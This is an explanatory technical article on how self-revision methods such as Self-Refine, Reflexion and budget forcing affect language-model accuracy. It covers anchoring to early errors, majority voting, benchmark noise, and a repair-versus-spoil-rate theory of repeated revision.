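# Self-revision and budget forcing in language models: when longer reasoning helps and when early errors persist

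## What it means to give a model more time on one answer

Test-time scaling means using extra computation when a trained language model answers a question, in the hope of a better answer. Sequential scaling, also called vertical scaling, extends a single line of reasoning, either by having the model revise a finished answer or by making it write more before it answers. An early example is Self-Refine, a loop in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. A later one is budget forcing, which controls the length of a model's written reasoning during generation. Parallel scaling instead has the model attempt the same question several times from scratch, then uses a rule to pick or combine the answers.

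### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In their mathematical account of the process, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

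$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". For three tokens, the formula multiplies the probability of the first, the probability of the second given the first, and the probability of the third given the first two. The tokens of a user's question come first, so every later factor depends on them. The prefix is the text that already exists when the model computes the next token.

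The formula is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any distribution over sequences and by itself implies nothing about mistakes. The consequences come from generating text in that order without going back. In ordinary generation, a model revises by adding text after the old text, which stays in the prefix unless somebody removes it. Baptista and colleagues also point out that one set of learned parameters serves every position in the sequence. The same function therefore writes and checks a draft, and only the prefix differs.

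The program can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives less probable tokens a greater chance of being drawn. Random draws let one model give several different answers to the same question, and parallel scaling depends on them. The methods discussed here were built for models that write from left to right, unlike diffusion language models, which generate a whole block of text together.

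### Reasoning traces and the marker that ends them

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The network runs once for each token, so a model that writes out its intermediate steps does more computation before it answers. Early on, users got ordinary models to write such traces by including worked examples in the prompt. A reasoning model doesn't need these examples because it is trained to write a long trace first.

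Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe one way to train such a model. They used a template that instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct final answers and the required format, without constraining the content of the reasoning. During training, the reasoning traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The longer preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold in frequency. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. These counts show that the model came to write as if it were checking its work, but they don't show whether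 the checks catch errors.

Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning takes fewer resources. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from another model. Their grader marked only 53.6% of those solutions correct. They kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning more than the correct answers.

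The reasoning trace closes with a tag called the end-of-thinking marker, after which the model writes its answer. The model predicts this marker as it does any other token, so at each step the marker has some probability given the prefix. In budget forcing, the program that controls generation changes when the trace ends by inserting the marker early or blocking it.

### One problem worked both ways

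Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and handing out 15. The right answer is 84 − 15 = 69, but the model miscalculates 7 × 12 as 74 in the first line of its trace and arrives at 59. Under sequential scaling, the model then keeps reasoning, which can turn out in at least two ways.

| | A continuation that repairs the slip | A continuation that repeats it |
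|---|---|---|
| First line | 7 × 12 = 74 | 7 × 12 = 74 |
| First answer | 74 − 15 = 59 | 74 − 15 = 59 |
| Second look | 7 × 12 = 70 + 14 = 84 | 59 + 15 = 74, which matches the total |
| Final answer | 84 − 15 = 69 | 59 |

The model can correct an error because the question is still in the prefix. It can multiply 7 by 12 again, and a different method will expose the conflict with 74. Muennighoff and colleagues give a real example. Their model counted the letter r in "raspberry", dropped one of the letters while spelling the word out, and got 2. When the program stopped the model from ending its trace and added "Wait", the model went back to the question, spelled the word again and got 3.

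The failure in the right-hand column is harder to spot because the arithmetic in its check is correct, given the starting value of 74. Nothing in the prefix marks that number as a mistake. In training text, a line that states a total mostly comes before lines that use it, so a model that has learned this pattern well will give a high probability to continuations that keep using 74. As a result, p(59 | question) may be low while p(59 | question, "7 × 12 = 74") is high. The tendency of later reasoning to stay close to an earlier mistake because the mistake is in the context is called anchoring to early errors.

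Under parallel scaling, the model starts each attempt from the question alone. Five attempts at 7 × 12 − 15 might end in 69, 59, 69, 69 and 99. The most frequent answer, 69, is correct. The second attempt miscalculated 7 × 12 as 74, and the last added 15 instead of subtracting it. Neither error affected the other attempts because it was never in their prefixes. For the same reason, an attempt can't build on another's partial progress on a hard problem. The attempts can still share errors because they come from the same model. If it consistently writes 74 for 7 × 12, most of the five attempts will contain that mistake.

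*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2025) formally distinguishes sequential from parallel methods. A sequential method computes each new state from the previous state and the problem, $n_{t+1}=R(n_t,p)$. A parallel method collects separate solutions and applies an aggregation function, $\hat{s}=A(s_1,\dots,s_k)$, which can succeed only if at least one solution is right and the function selects it. Hybrids combine the two. The survey adds a separate class, internal scaling, for reasoning models that decide how long to reason, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues count any long trace as sequential. The broader definition is better for studying early errors, because later steps depend on earlier ones regardless of what sets the length.

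### Pass rates and majority votes

The pass rate of a model on a problem is the share of sampled attempts that end in the right answer. If $c_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimate from $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass rate}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i$$

Papers report the average of this figure over a benchmark as pass@1. The evaluation in *DeepSeek-R1* used 64 attempts per question on the smaller test sets and 16 on a larger one.

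The pass rate also gives a baseline for judging revision. Suppose the model solves the pencil problem in 80% of fresh attempts. After a mistake, discarding the trace and starting again still has an 80% chance of success, because nothing carries over. Keeping the failed attempt in context helps if continuing from it succeeds more than 80% of the time, and does harm if the rate is lower. Both rates have to come from the same problems. Across a whole test set, the questions a model gets wrong the first time are harder on average, so a low repair rate on them doesn't necessarily indicate anchoring.

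Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several independent attempts and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it with the rule

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

which counts how many of the $m$ attempts gave each answer and takes the largest count. Their reasoning was that correct solutions agree on the answer even when they take different routes, while mistakes tend to scatter.

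With a pass rate of 80%, the chance that at least three of five attempts are right is about 94%. Voting can also work with a pass rate below one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are spread thinly over many values, so with enough samples the right answer is still the most common. Voting can do worse than a single attempt when errors coincide. If the pass rate is 40% and every wrong attempt gives the same number, a vote among five is right only about 32% of the time. Voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other, so it works better for arithmetic than for essays.

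### The tests behind the numbers

Three sets of questions recur in this literature, all of them with short answers that a program can grade.

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Each exam gives students three hours to solve 15 problems with integer answers from 0 to 999, and there are two exams a year (*AIME 2026*). MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues chose to represent the larger MATH test set (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question entered the Diamond set only if both expert annotators answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts, who had web access, got it wrong.

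| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 percentage points | about 0.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | near zero |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | 25% |

The third column deserves more attention than it usually gets because a year of AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra problem solved moves the score by 3.3 points. The gain from budget forcing on AIME 2024, from 50% to 57%, is two problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 9 points by luck alone. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across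 their benchmarks, with AIME among the worst affected, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces this variation, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

These tests have also become too easy for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, which leaves about seven wrong answers in the entire set. Vals AI's *MATH 500* is an archived page with a top score of 96.4%, and LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* lists several models above 97%. Studying how a model handles its own mistakes requires plenty of them, so researchers need weaker models or harder questions. Findings from weaker models may not apply to the best current ones.

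### Correction or repetition

Muennighoff and colleagues expected sequential scaling to do better than parallel scaling because later steps can build on intermediate results. However, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, see little evidence so far that existing sequential methods solve problems that repeated sampling could not. They propose that sequences of revisions fall into attractors, which are sets of answers that a method is unlikely to leave once it has reached them. They suggest that one possible cause is a bias in models towards reusing the reasoning already in the prompt.

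A model that rechecks its work and returns to the same answer has done well if that answer is the correct 69, but has wasted the effort if it is the incorrect 59. Both cases look the same from the outside, because the model writes more text and its answer doesn't change. A rise in accuracy after revision is also ambiguous, since a fresh attempt with the same amount of computation might have produced it. The evidence has to separate these cases well enough to show whether a second look corrects the first or repeats it.

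## How Self-Refine and budget forcing work

Self-Refine and budget forcing both let a model re-examine its own work without changing its parameters. In Self-Refine, the model finishes a draft, then gets separate instructions for criticising and rewriting it. Budget forcing works within a single reasoning trace and adds at most a few words to it.

### Self-Refine: draft, feedback, rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, used one model as writer, critic and editor. A program calls it with a different prompt for each job:

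```
draft   = model(drafting_prompt + question)
history = draft
repeat up to max_rounds times:
    feedback = model(feedback_prompt + question + draft)
    if feedback meets the stopping rule: leave the loop
    history  = history + feedback
    draft    = model(refine_prompt + question + history)
    history  = history + draft
return draft
```

The feedback call and the rewriting call have different prefixes. If $x$ is the question, $y_t$ the draft after $t$ rewrites, $fb_t$ the feedback on it, and $\|$ means joining two texts, then

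$$fb_t=\mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}}\,\|\,x\,\|\,y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1}=\mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}}\,\|\,x\,\|\,y_0\,\|\,fb_0\,\|\dots\|\,y_t\,\|\,fb_t)$$

The critic gets only the question and the latest draft, while the editor gets every draft and all the feedback so far. Madaan and colleagues kept this history so that the model could avoid repeating past mistakes, but it also keeps those mistakes in the editor's prefix. In the pencil problem, the model would have the line 7 × 12 = 74 in its prefix when it criticised the first draft and at every rewrite.

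Self-Refine needs no training, but people must write a few examples for each task. The drafting prompt contains questions with answers, the feedback prompt adds feedback on those answers, and the revision prompt also adds improved answers. Madaan and colleagues wanted the feedback to be specific, pointing to particular phrases in the draft, and actionable, proposing a change. In one example, a function adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop makes the function slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 could replace it, and the rewritten function uses the formula.

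Self-Refine's prompt for arithmetic problems presupposes that the draft contains an error. In its worked example, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each. A faulty solution, written as a short program, gives one cup the price of one plate, so it returns $6,000. Below it, Madaan and colleagues wrote that the code contains an error, which can be found by checking the code block by block. The example feedback approves the lines about plates and explains why the line about cups is wrong. The corrected program computes (6 × 6,000 − 1,200) ÷ 240, or $145 a cup. This is a sensible way to look for a mistake in a wrong draft, but when the draft is right, the model has to contradict its instructions to leave the answer alone.

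The stopping rule varies with the task. The program can stop after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal, such as a score or a note that nothing is missing. Most of the tests allowed at most four rounds. The program normally returns the last draft, which isn't always the best one. In one run, the model scored its four successive attempts at inventing an acronym 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For acronyms, the program therefore returned the attempt with the highest score. It did the same for dialogue but excluded the first draft, so it couldn't return that draft even when the rewrites were worse.

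Madaan and colleagues also ran a version for arithmetic in which the program compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a rewrite only when the answer was wrong, so correct answers were never revised. The answer key supplies the hardest part of the criticism, so this version doesn't count as self-correction without outside feedback. Without the key, Self-Refine hardly changed the arithmetic scores, though its gains on tasks such as dialogue were large.

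### Reflexion: keeping the lesson and restarting the attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) changed what passes from one attempt to the next. One model, the actor, attempts a task. An evaluator scores the attempt, and another model uses both the attempt and the score to write a short reflection on what went wrong. The program stores the reflection and includes it in the prompt for the next attempt. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the program ends without one. To save space, Shinn and colleagues usually kept only the last one to three reflections.

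Reflexion tests an agent in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. In a common failure, the agent wrongly believed it was holding an object, then continued for many steps without tracing the problem back to that mistake. After a failure, the program resets the environment, and the agent's next attempt begins with a written reflection that warns about the mistake instead of the long sequence of actions that followed from it. A simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. An agent that restarted without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

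Outside information often enters through the evaluator. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a grader compared each answer with the correct one and reported success or failure, so the model only had to work out why it had failed. For programming problems, the model wrote its own tests and the program ran them, which gives a weaker signal because the tests themselves can be wrong.

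On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues tested a version in which the model read its most recent attempt before trying again, and another that added the reflection step. Both versions used the grader. The reflections raised accuracy by a further 8 percentage points, or about eight more correct answers on the 100-question test. This is modest evidence that a written diagnosis is more useful to a model than its failed attempt alone.

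### Budget forcing in both directions

Budget forcing involves no critic and almost no instructions. Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the length of a reasoning trace through the end-of-thinking marker. To shorten a trace, the program inserts the marker when the trace reaches a token limit, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer from whatever reasoning it has written. To lengthen a trace, the program lets the model run until it predicts the marker, throws the marker away and adds the continuation cue "Wait". The two directions fit into one procedure:

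```
trace = ""
extensions_left = N
repeat:
    let the model continue question + trace
        until it predicts end_marker or trace reaches limit
    if trace has reached limit or extensions_left = 0: leave the loop
    trace = trace + "Wait"
    extensions_left = extensions_left - 1
answer = model(question + trace + end_marker + "Final Answer:")
```

A program can also intervene one step earlier, in the numbers from which the model's probabilities come. For every entry $v$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, and the probability of that entry is

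$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), the researchers counted the tokens in the reasoning trace. When the count reached the limit, they set every logit to minus infinity except that of the marker that ends the reasoning, which gave the marker a probability of 1. They had to start the counter in "thinking" mode because the prompt template already included the opening tag, and a counter that waited for the model to write that tag would never have started.

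Setting only the marker's logit to minus infinity prevents the model from stopping and multiplies every other probability by $1/(1-p(\text{marker}))$. If the marker had a probability of 0.95, a word with a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.20. The model still chooses the next word and might go on to restate its answer. Adding "Wait" also fixes the next word as one that tends to come before a reconsideration.

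Developers now offer the shortening half of budget forcing as an ordinary product feature. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes a setting that limits delay or cost by forcing the closing tag once a request has used up its allowance. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has a similar component, documented in *thinking budget state*. The lengthening half has remained mostly a research tool. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used both halves to hold each trace near a chosen length, adding "Wait" when the model tried to stop early and inserting the closing tag when the budget ran out.

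Budget-forcing experiments differ in small ways that affect what they measure. To shorten a trace, *Budget Internalization* (2026) cut it off, inserted the marker and the opening words of an answer in the benchmark's format, and let the model complete the answer within a short limit. At the tightest setting on AIME, a response averaged about 4,180 tokens, of which the reasoning could take up to 4,096, so nearly all the computation came before the forced answer. To lengthen a trace, the paper took a completed response, discarded the final answer, removed the marker and appended "Wait". If the final answer had been left in place, the model would have been revising a finished response, which is closer to Self-Refine. The model may still see its earlier conclusion, though, because a trace often states the answer before it ends.

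### How s1-32B was made, and the raspberry example

Muennighoff and colleagues built a model, s1-32B, to test budget forcing. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and a pool of about 59,000 questions, which they narrowed to 1,000 by selecting for quality, difficulty and diversity. They removed badly formatted items, dropped any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled the rest across subject areas, favouring questions with longer reasoning traces. The traces and answers for the final 1,000 came from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model.

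Training on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. The model learned to predict the traces and answers token by token. Budget forcing was used only after training, when the model answered questions. The short training run made the experiment easy for other groups to repeat, but the experiment did not show how far the method depends on this particular model. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul examined that question in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* by testing budget forcing on other model families, on models without reasoning training and with other cue words.

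In the raspberry example, the model's first spelling left out one of the two r's near the end, so its running count finished at 2. It wrote down that answer and tried to end the trace. After the forced "Wait", it reread the question, spelled out all nine letters and counted three r's.

The correction depended on rereading the question, because a second count of the letters in the faulty spelling would have given 2 again. The word "Wait" contained no hint to reread the question and no sign that the answer was wrong. According to a comment in the code that Muennighoff and colleagues released, the exact text in the paper came from an earlier version of s1, so running the code with the final model may give different output. A single chosen example can't show how often models reread the question instead of their own notes.

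### Criticism, context and cost

Self-Refine and budget forcing differ in several ways that matter for early errors. The table covers budget forcing only when it extends reasoning, because cutting reasoning short gives the model no chance to recheck its work.

| | Self-Refine | Budget forcing, lengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the criticism | The same model, in a separate call with a task-specific prompt | The same model, continuing after a short cue |
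| Earlier work in view | Latest draft for the critic; all drafts and feedback for the editor | The entire trace |
| Work in one round | New feedback and a complete new draft | A continuation of any length up to the limit |
| End of the process | A signal in the feedback, or a cap on rounds | A set number of blocked stops, or a token limit |

In Self-Refine, the model receives its draft in a separate call, with an instruction to look for faults. In budget forcing, the model continues the draft as part of the same unfinished output. The separate call might make the model more likely to reject its earlier answer, but with either method, a wrong number in the draft stays in the prefix, along with any argument that supports it. Neither method adds information about the problem. Unless an answer key or a test controls the loop, both are self-correction without outside feedback.

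The compute needed for a round of Self-Refine is fairly predictable. If each draft takes 300 tokens and each piece of feedback 200, four full rounds require nine calls, in which the model writes 2,300 tokens. In the four rewriting calls, the model also reads a history that grows from 500 to 2,000 tokens, 5,000 in total, in addition to the question and the prompt's examples. Reading is faster per token than writing because a model can process existing text in parallel, but the total reading grows with the square of the number of rounds.

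The number of tokens that a "Wait" adds is harder to predict, because the program sets how many times the model must continue, but the model largely determines how long each continuation runs. It may reconsider for thousands of tokens or confirm its answer in one line and try to stop again. The code for s1 only requires at least one new token before the next stop. A fair comparison between runs therefore has to count tokens rather than cues.

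The context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle at once, limits both methods. For s1-32B, that limit is 32,768 tokens. The released code allows up to 32,000 for reasoning, which leaves 768 for the final answer. If the first pass takes 20,000 tokens, all the extensions have to fit into the remaining 12,000. Self-Refine reaches the same limit by accumulating drafts. This mattered little with the short answers of 2023, but three drafts of 10,000 tokens each would nearly fill a window of that size.

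Repetition can make further rounds useless well before the context window is full. Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the marker too often could make the model loop instead of reasoning further. Each copy of a passage in the prefix makes another copy more likely, and their released code uses greedy decoding, which has no randomness to break the pattern. When Madaan and colleagues tried Self-Refine with Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, the model also often repeated its previous output instead of improving it, even when they supplied the feedback themselves.

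A different cue can help. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes how to train models to mark new attempts and reflections with explicit tags. After a first pass of up to 4,096 tokens, the researchers added the tag for a new attempt and let the model continue to 8,192. They attribute part of the improvement to cases where the tag broke a loop. That part shouldn't count as evidence that the model found a mistake in its reasoning.

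### Reconsideration without a cue

Reasoning models also write "wait" without any intervention, as the counts from DeepSeek-R1's training showed. Zhang and colleagues write the model's decision to stop as $\text{stop}(z_t)=\pi_\theta(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the current state of the reasoning and $\pi_\theta$ is the stopping behaviour the model learned in training. Budget forcing overrides that behaviour, while Self-Refine leaves it unchanged within each call and adds more calls afterwards.

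The position of "wait" matters as well as its source. A model writes "wait" itself when the preceding text makes that word a likely continuation, perhaps because two results conflict or a step looks odd. Budget forcing inserts "Wait" where the model was about to finish, usually just after it has settled on an answer, whether or not anything in the trace suggests a problem. A model might therefore catch errors much more often after one kind of "wait" than the other, so we can't infer its success rate for one from its success rate for the other.

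A trace can also contain both forced and model-written instances of "Wait", because a reasoning model may write several more of its own after a forced one. They look alike in the finished text, so telling them apart requires a record of where the program intervened.

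## Theory: when revision should raise or lower accuracy

When a model revises its answers to a set of questions, it corrects some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. Counting both gives a simple theory of repeated revision, but it doesn't explain why some wrong answers persist. Explaining that requires examining how failed attempts differ from successful ones and what a model can learn from them.

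### Repairs and losses

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy before a revision, $r$ the chance that the revision repairs a wrong answer, and $c$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The accuracy afterwards is

$$a'=a(1-c)+(1-a)r$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that become right. For a single round this is plain arithmetic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, a paper from the EMNLP conference, made it a theory of repeated revision by assuming that $r$ and $c$ stay the same from round to round. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is then

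$$a_t=L+(1-r-c)^t(a_0-L),\qquad L=\frac{r}{r+c}$$

At the limit $L$, repairs and losses cancel out. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to $L$ by $1-r-c$. From a starting accuracy of 60%, fairly small differences in the rates send accuracy in opposite directions:

| Rounds of revision | r = 0.15, c = 0.05 | r = 0.10, c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 63% | 55% |
| 2 | 65.4% | 51.3% |
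| 5 | 70.1% | 44.7% |
| 10 | 73.4% | 41.1% |
| Limit | 75% | 40% |

At the rates in the middle column, the first round of revision corrects 6 of every 100 answers and turns 3 from right to wrong. At the rates in the right column, it corrects 4 and turns 9 from right to wrong.

The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues checked this with Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, by giving it sets of first answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct. Accuracy converged on the same value each time. The limit is an upper bound, as they call it, only for a model that starts below it. A model that started at 80% with the rates in the middle column would fall to 75%. The Llama model's accuracy fell towards its limit when they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

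If the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the answer key, $c$ is zero and the accuracy limit is 100%. With $r=0.15$, five rounds then raise accuracy from 60% to 82%, instead of to 70%. The model is no better at repairing mistakes, and accuracy is higher only because correct answers are never revised.

The same formula helps explain anchoring. On a question with a pass rate of $p$, a model that ignored its earlier answer and started afresh would have $r=p$ and $c=1-p$, so its accuracy would stay at $p$. If it instead repeats its earlier answer nine times out of ten and starts afresh the tenth time, both rates fall to a tenth of those values. On the pencil problem, with a pass rate of 80%, $r$ falls from 0.80 to 0.08 and $c$ from 0.20 to 0.02, so the limit is still 0.08/0.10, or 80%. Repetition by itself therefore wastes computation without lowering accuracy. Revision raises accuracy above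 $p$ if the model drops wrong answers more readily than right ones and the replacements are as good as fresh attempts, and lowers it if the model drops right answers more readily.

### Why accurate models have more to lose

Rearranging the formula gives the repair rate that a revision needs to raise accuracy:

$$r>\frac{a}{1-a}\,c$$

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the multiplier in front of $c$ rises steeply with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a procedure that turns more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer.

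*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) includes two cases that show the effect. The second uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Spoil rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Repair rate needed to break even | 4.0% | 45.6% |
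| Accuracy after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The repair rates are equal, and the larger model changes a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still loses accuracy because it has so many right answers to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B's gain may be overstated, since 17.4% is an unusually low score for that model on GSM8K. Zhang marks unreadable answers as wrong and warns that the answer-extraction method can change the results, so some of the repairs may have fixed only the format.

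Calculating the two rates requires a record of each question before and after revision, because the total scores aren't enough. Reitich gives the example of a published test in which GPT-4's score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one round of revision. The model might have spoiled 8 correct answers and repaired none of its 9 mistakes, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9, so its repair rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

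A model's rates depend on the questions, the prompt and the rest of the context. *Confidence v.s. Critique (2024)*, an earlier paper by Yang's group, reports a trade-off between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones when prompts or worked examples change a model's behaviour. A prompt that makes a model more willing to change its answers can therefore raise $r$ and still lower the limit, if it raises $c$ by a larger proportion.

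### Why the repair rate falls

Yang and colleagues estimated both rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. Across eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. In these tests, however, the model saw only the question and its latest answer. With Self-Refine and budget forcing, the model also sees its earlier work, so a third revision can differ from the first in ways that two constant rates don't capture. Yang and colleagues' theory does not yet cover long reasoning traces.

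A second test is harder to interpret. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared predicted limits with a reasoning model's final accuracy on five benchmarks. The average difference was 2.88%, and on three benchmarks it was 0.1% or less. Part of that agreement may be automatic, which makes this a weaker test than a forecast from the first round. Once accuracy has settled, repairs must equal losses, so rates measured in those rounds will always give a limit equal to the observed accuracy.

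The assumption of a constant $r$ is also doubtful because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has 60 of 100 questions right and, for simplicity, never spoils a right answer. Of the 40 it has wrong, 20 are easier questions with a 30% chance of repair per round, and 20 are hard ones it will never repair. The pooled repair rate starts at 15%. After one round, 14 easier questions and 20 hard ones remain wrong, and the rate is 12.4%. It is 9.9% after two rounds and 7.7% after three. Each question's chance of repair stays the same, but the pooled rate falls because the easier questions leave the pool as they are repaired. A constant rate would predict an eventual accuracy of 100%, but this model can't get past 80%.

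The spoil rate also tends to fall, because the correct answers that remain after several rounds are mostly ones the model was unlikely to change. Spoiled answers to easier questions go back into the pool of wrong answers, which slows the fall in $r$. These effects can be small over a few rounds. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Accuracy after repeated revision varies widely among hard problems. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model alternate between checking and rewriting its solution for 80 rounds on each of nine AIME problems that it had got wrong even by majority vote. Over the last ten rounds, its accuracy was 80% on one problem, 65% on another, between 20% and 40% on three, and 6% or less on the other four. A single pair of rates can't describe all nine. Revision brought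 accuracy to 25% on one problem that the model had failed in all 128 fresh attempts, which is a point in its favour. But each 80-round run took 160 calls after the first answer, more than all the fresh attempts together.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate $r$ and $c$ for each question, which would make it possible to revise only where revision should help. They found the estimates too unstable and went back to averages over each dataset.

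Differences in the kind of mistake may also explain why some models stop improving early. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction (2026)*, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept correcting errors through three rounds, reaching correction rates of 68% and 61%, while a DeepSeek model levelled off at 20% after the first round. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors, such as setting the problem up wrongly, which rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal. That is plausible, but a comparison of three models can't separate the effect of error depth from that of the models' other differences.

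### What failure reveals about a prefix

Failed attempts differ from successful ones even on a single question. Let $V(t)$ be the chance that a trace ends in the right answer, given its first $t$ tokens, if the model samples the rest the same way it sampled those tokens. $V(0)$ is then the pass rate.

Averaged over all traces, $V(t)$ stays at $V(0)$, because the chance of success from any prefix is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probability of writing that token. Individual steps can raise or lower the chance, but these changes average to zero. A quantity with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling (2026)* compares a martingale to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the present holdings.

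Now keep only the traces that failed. A trace whose prefix has value $V(t)$ goes on to fail with probability $1-V(t)$, so this group contains more than its share of poor prefixes. Weighting each prefix by its chance of failure gives

$$E[V(t)\mid\text{failed}]=\frac{E[V(t)(1-V(t))]}{1-V(0)}=\frac{V(0)-E[V(t)^2]}{1-V(0)}$$

where $E$ means the average. As traces get longer, their prospects spread out towards 0 and 1. The average of $V(t)^2$ can therefore grow but never shrink, and the average over failed traces can't rise with $t$. At the very end it is zero.

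Take a question with a pass rate of 50%. After its first few lines, half the traces have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. Of 100 traces, 50 fail: 10 from the good half and 40 from the poor half. The average chance of success at that point in the failed traces was

$$\frac{10\times0.8+40\times0.2}{50}=0.32$$

The formula gives the same result. The average of $V(t)^2$ is 0.34, and (0.50 − 0.34)/0.50 = 0.32.

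Suppose a researcher collects the 50 failed traces, cuts them at this point and has the model continue each one many times. It will succeed 32% of the time, compared with 50% when it starts from the question alone. This drop after a failed prefix is expected of any sampler whose chance of success depends on how its trace began. The calculation assumes no tendency to copy or defend what is already written, so the drop does not by itself show anchoring. To show that bias, researchers need another comparison, which is one reason to study errors that they have put into the context themselves.

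The fall matters when someone knows that an attempt failed, because starting again then does at least as well, on average, as resuming partway through. Without that knowledge, restarting has no average advantage, because average accuracy over all prefixes, good and bad, is still 50%.

In contrast to failed traces, *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning (2026)* proves that the chance of success rises in expectation along traces that end correctly. In the example, the average chance for successful traces at the cut was 68%. The direction of the trend therefore doesn't show that each step helped in a successful trace or that the model kept a mistake in a failed one.

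These results concern averages, and a single failed trace can include points where a correct answer was likely. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely (2025)* took traces in which a small reasoning model ended with a wrong answer and estimated how often the model would have answered correctly if stopped at various earlier points. A substantial number of these traces had at least one point where the chance was high, although taking the highest of several noisy estimates exaggerates this somewhat. Still, a wrong final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning was bad from the start.

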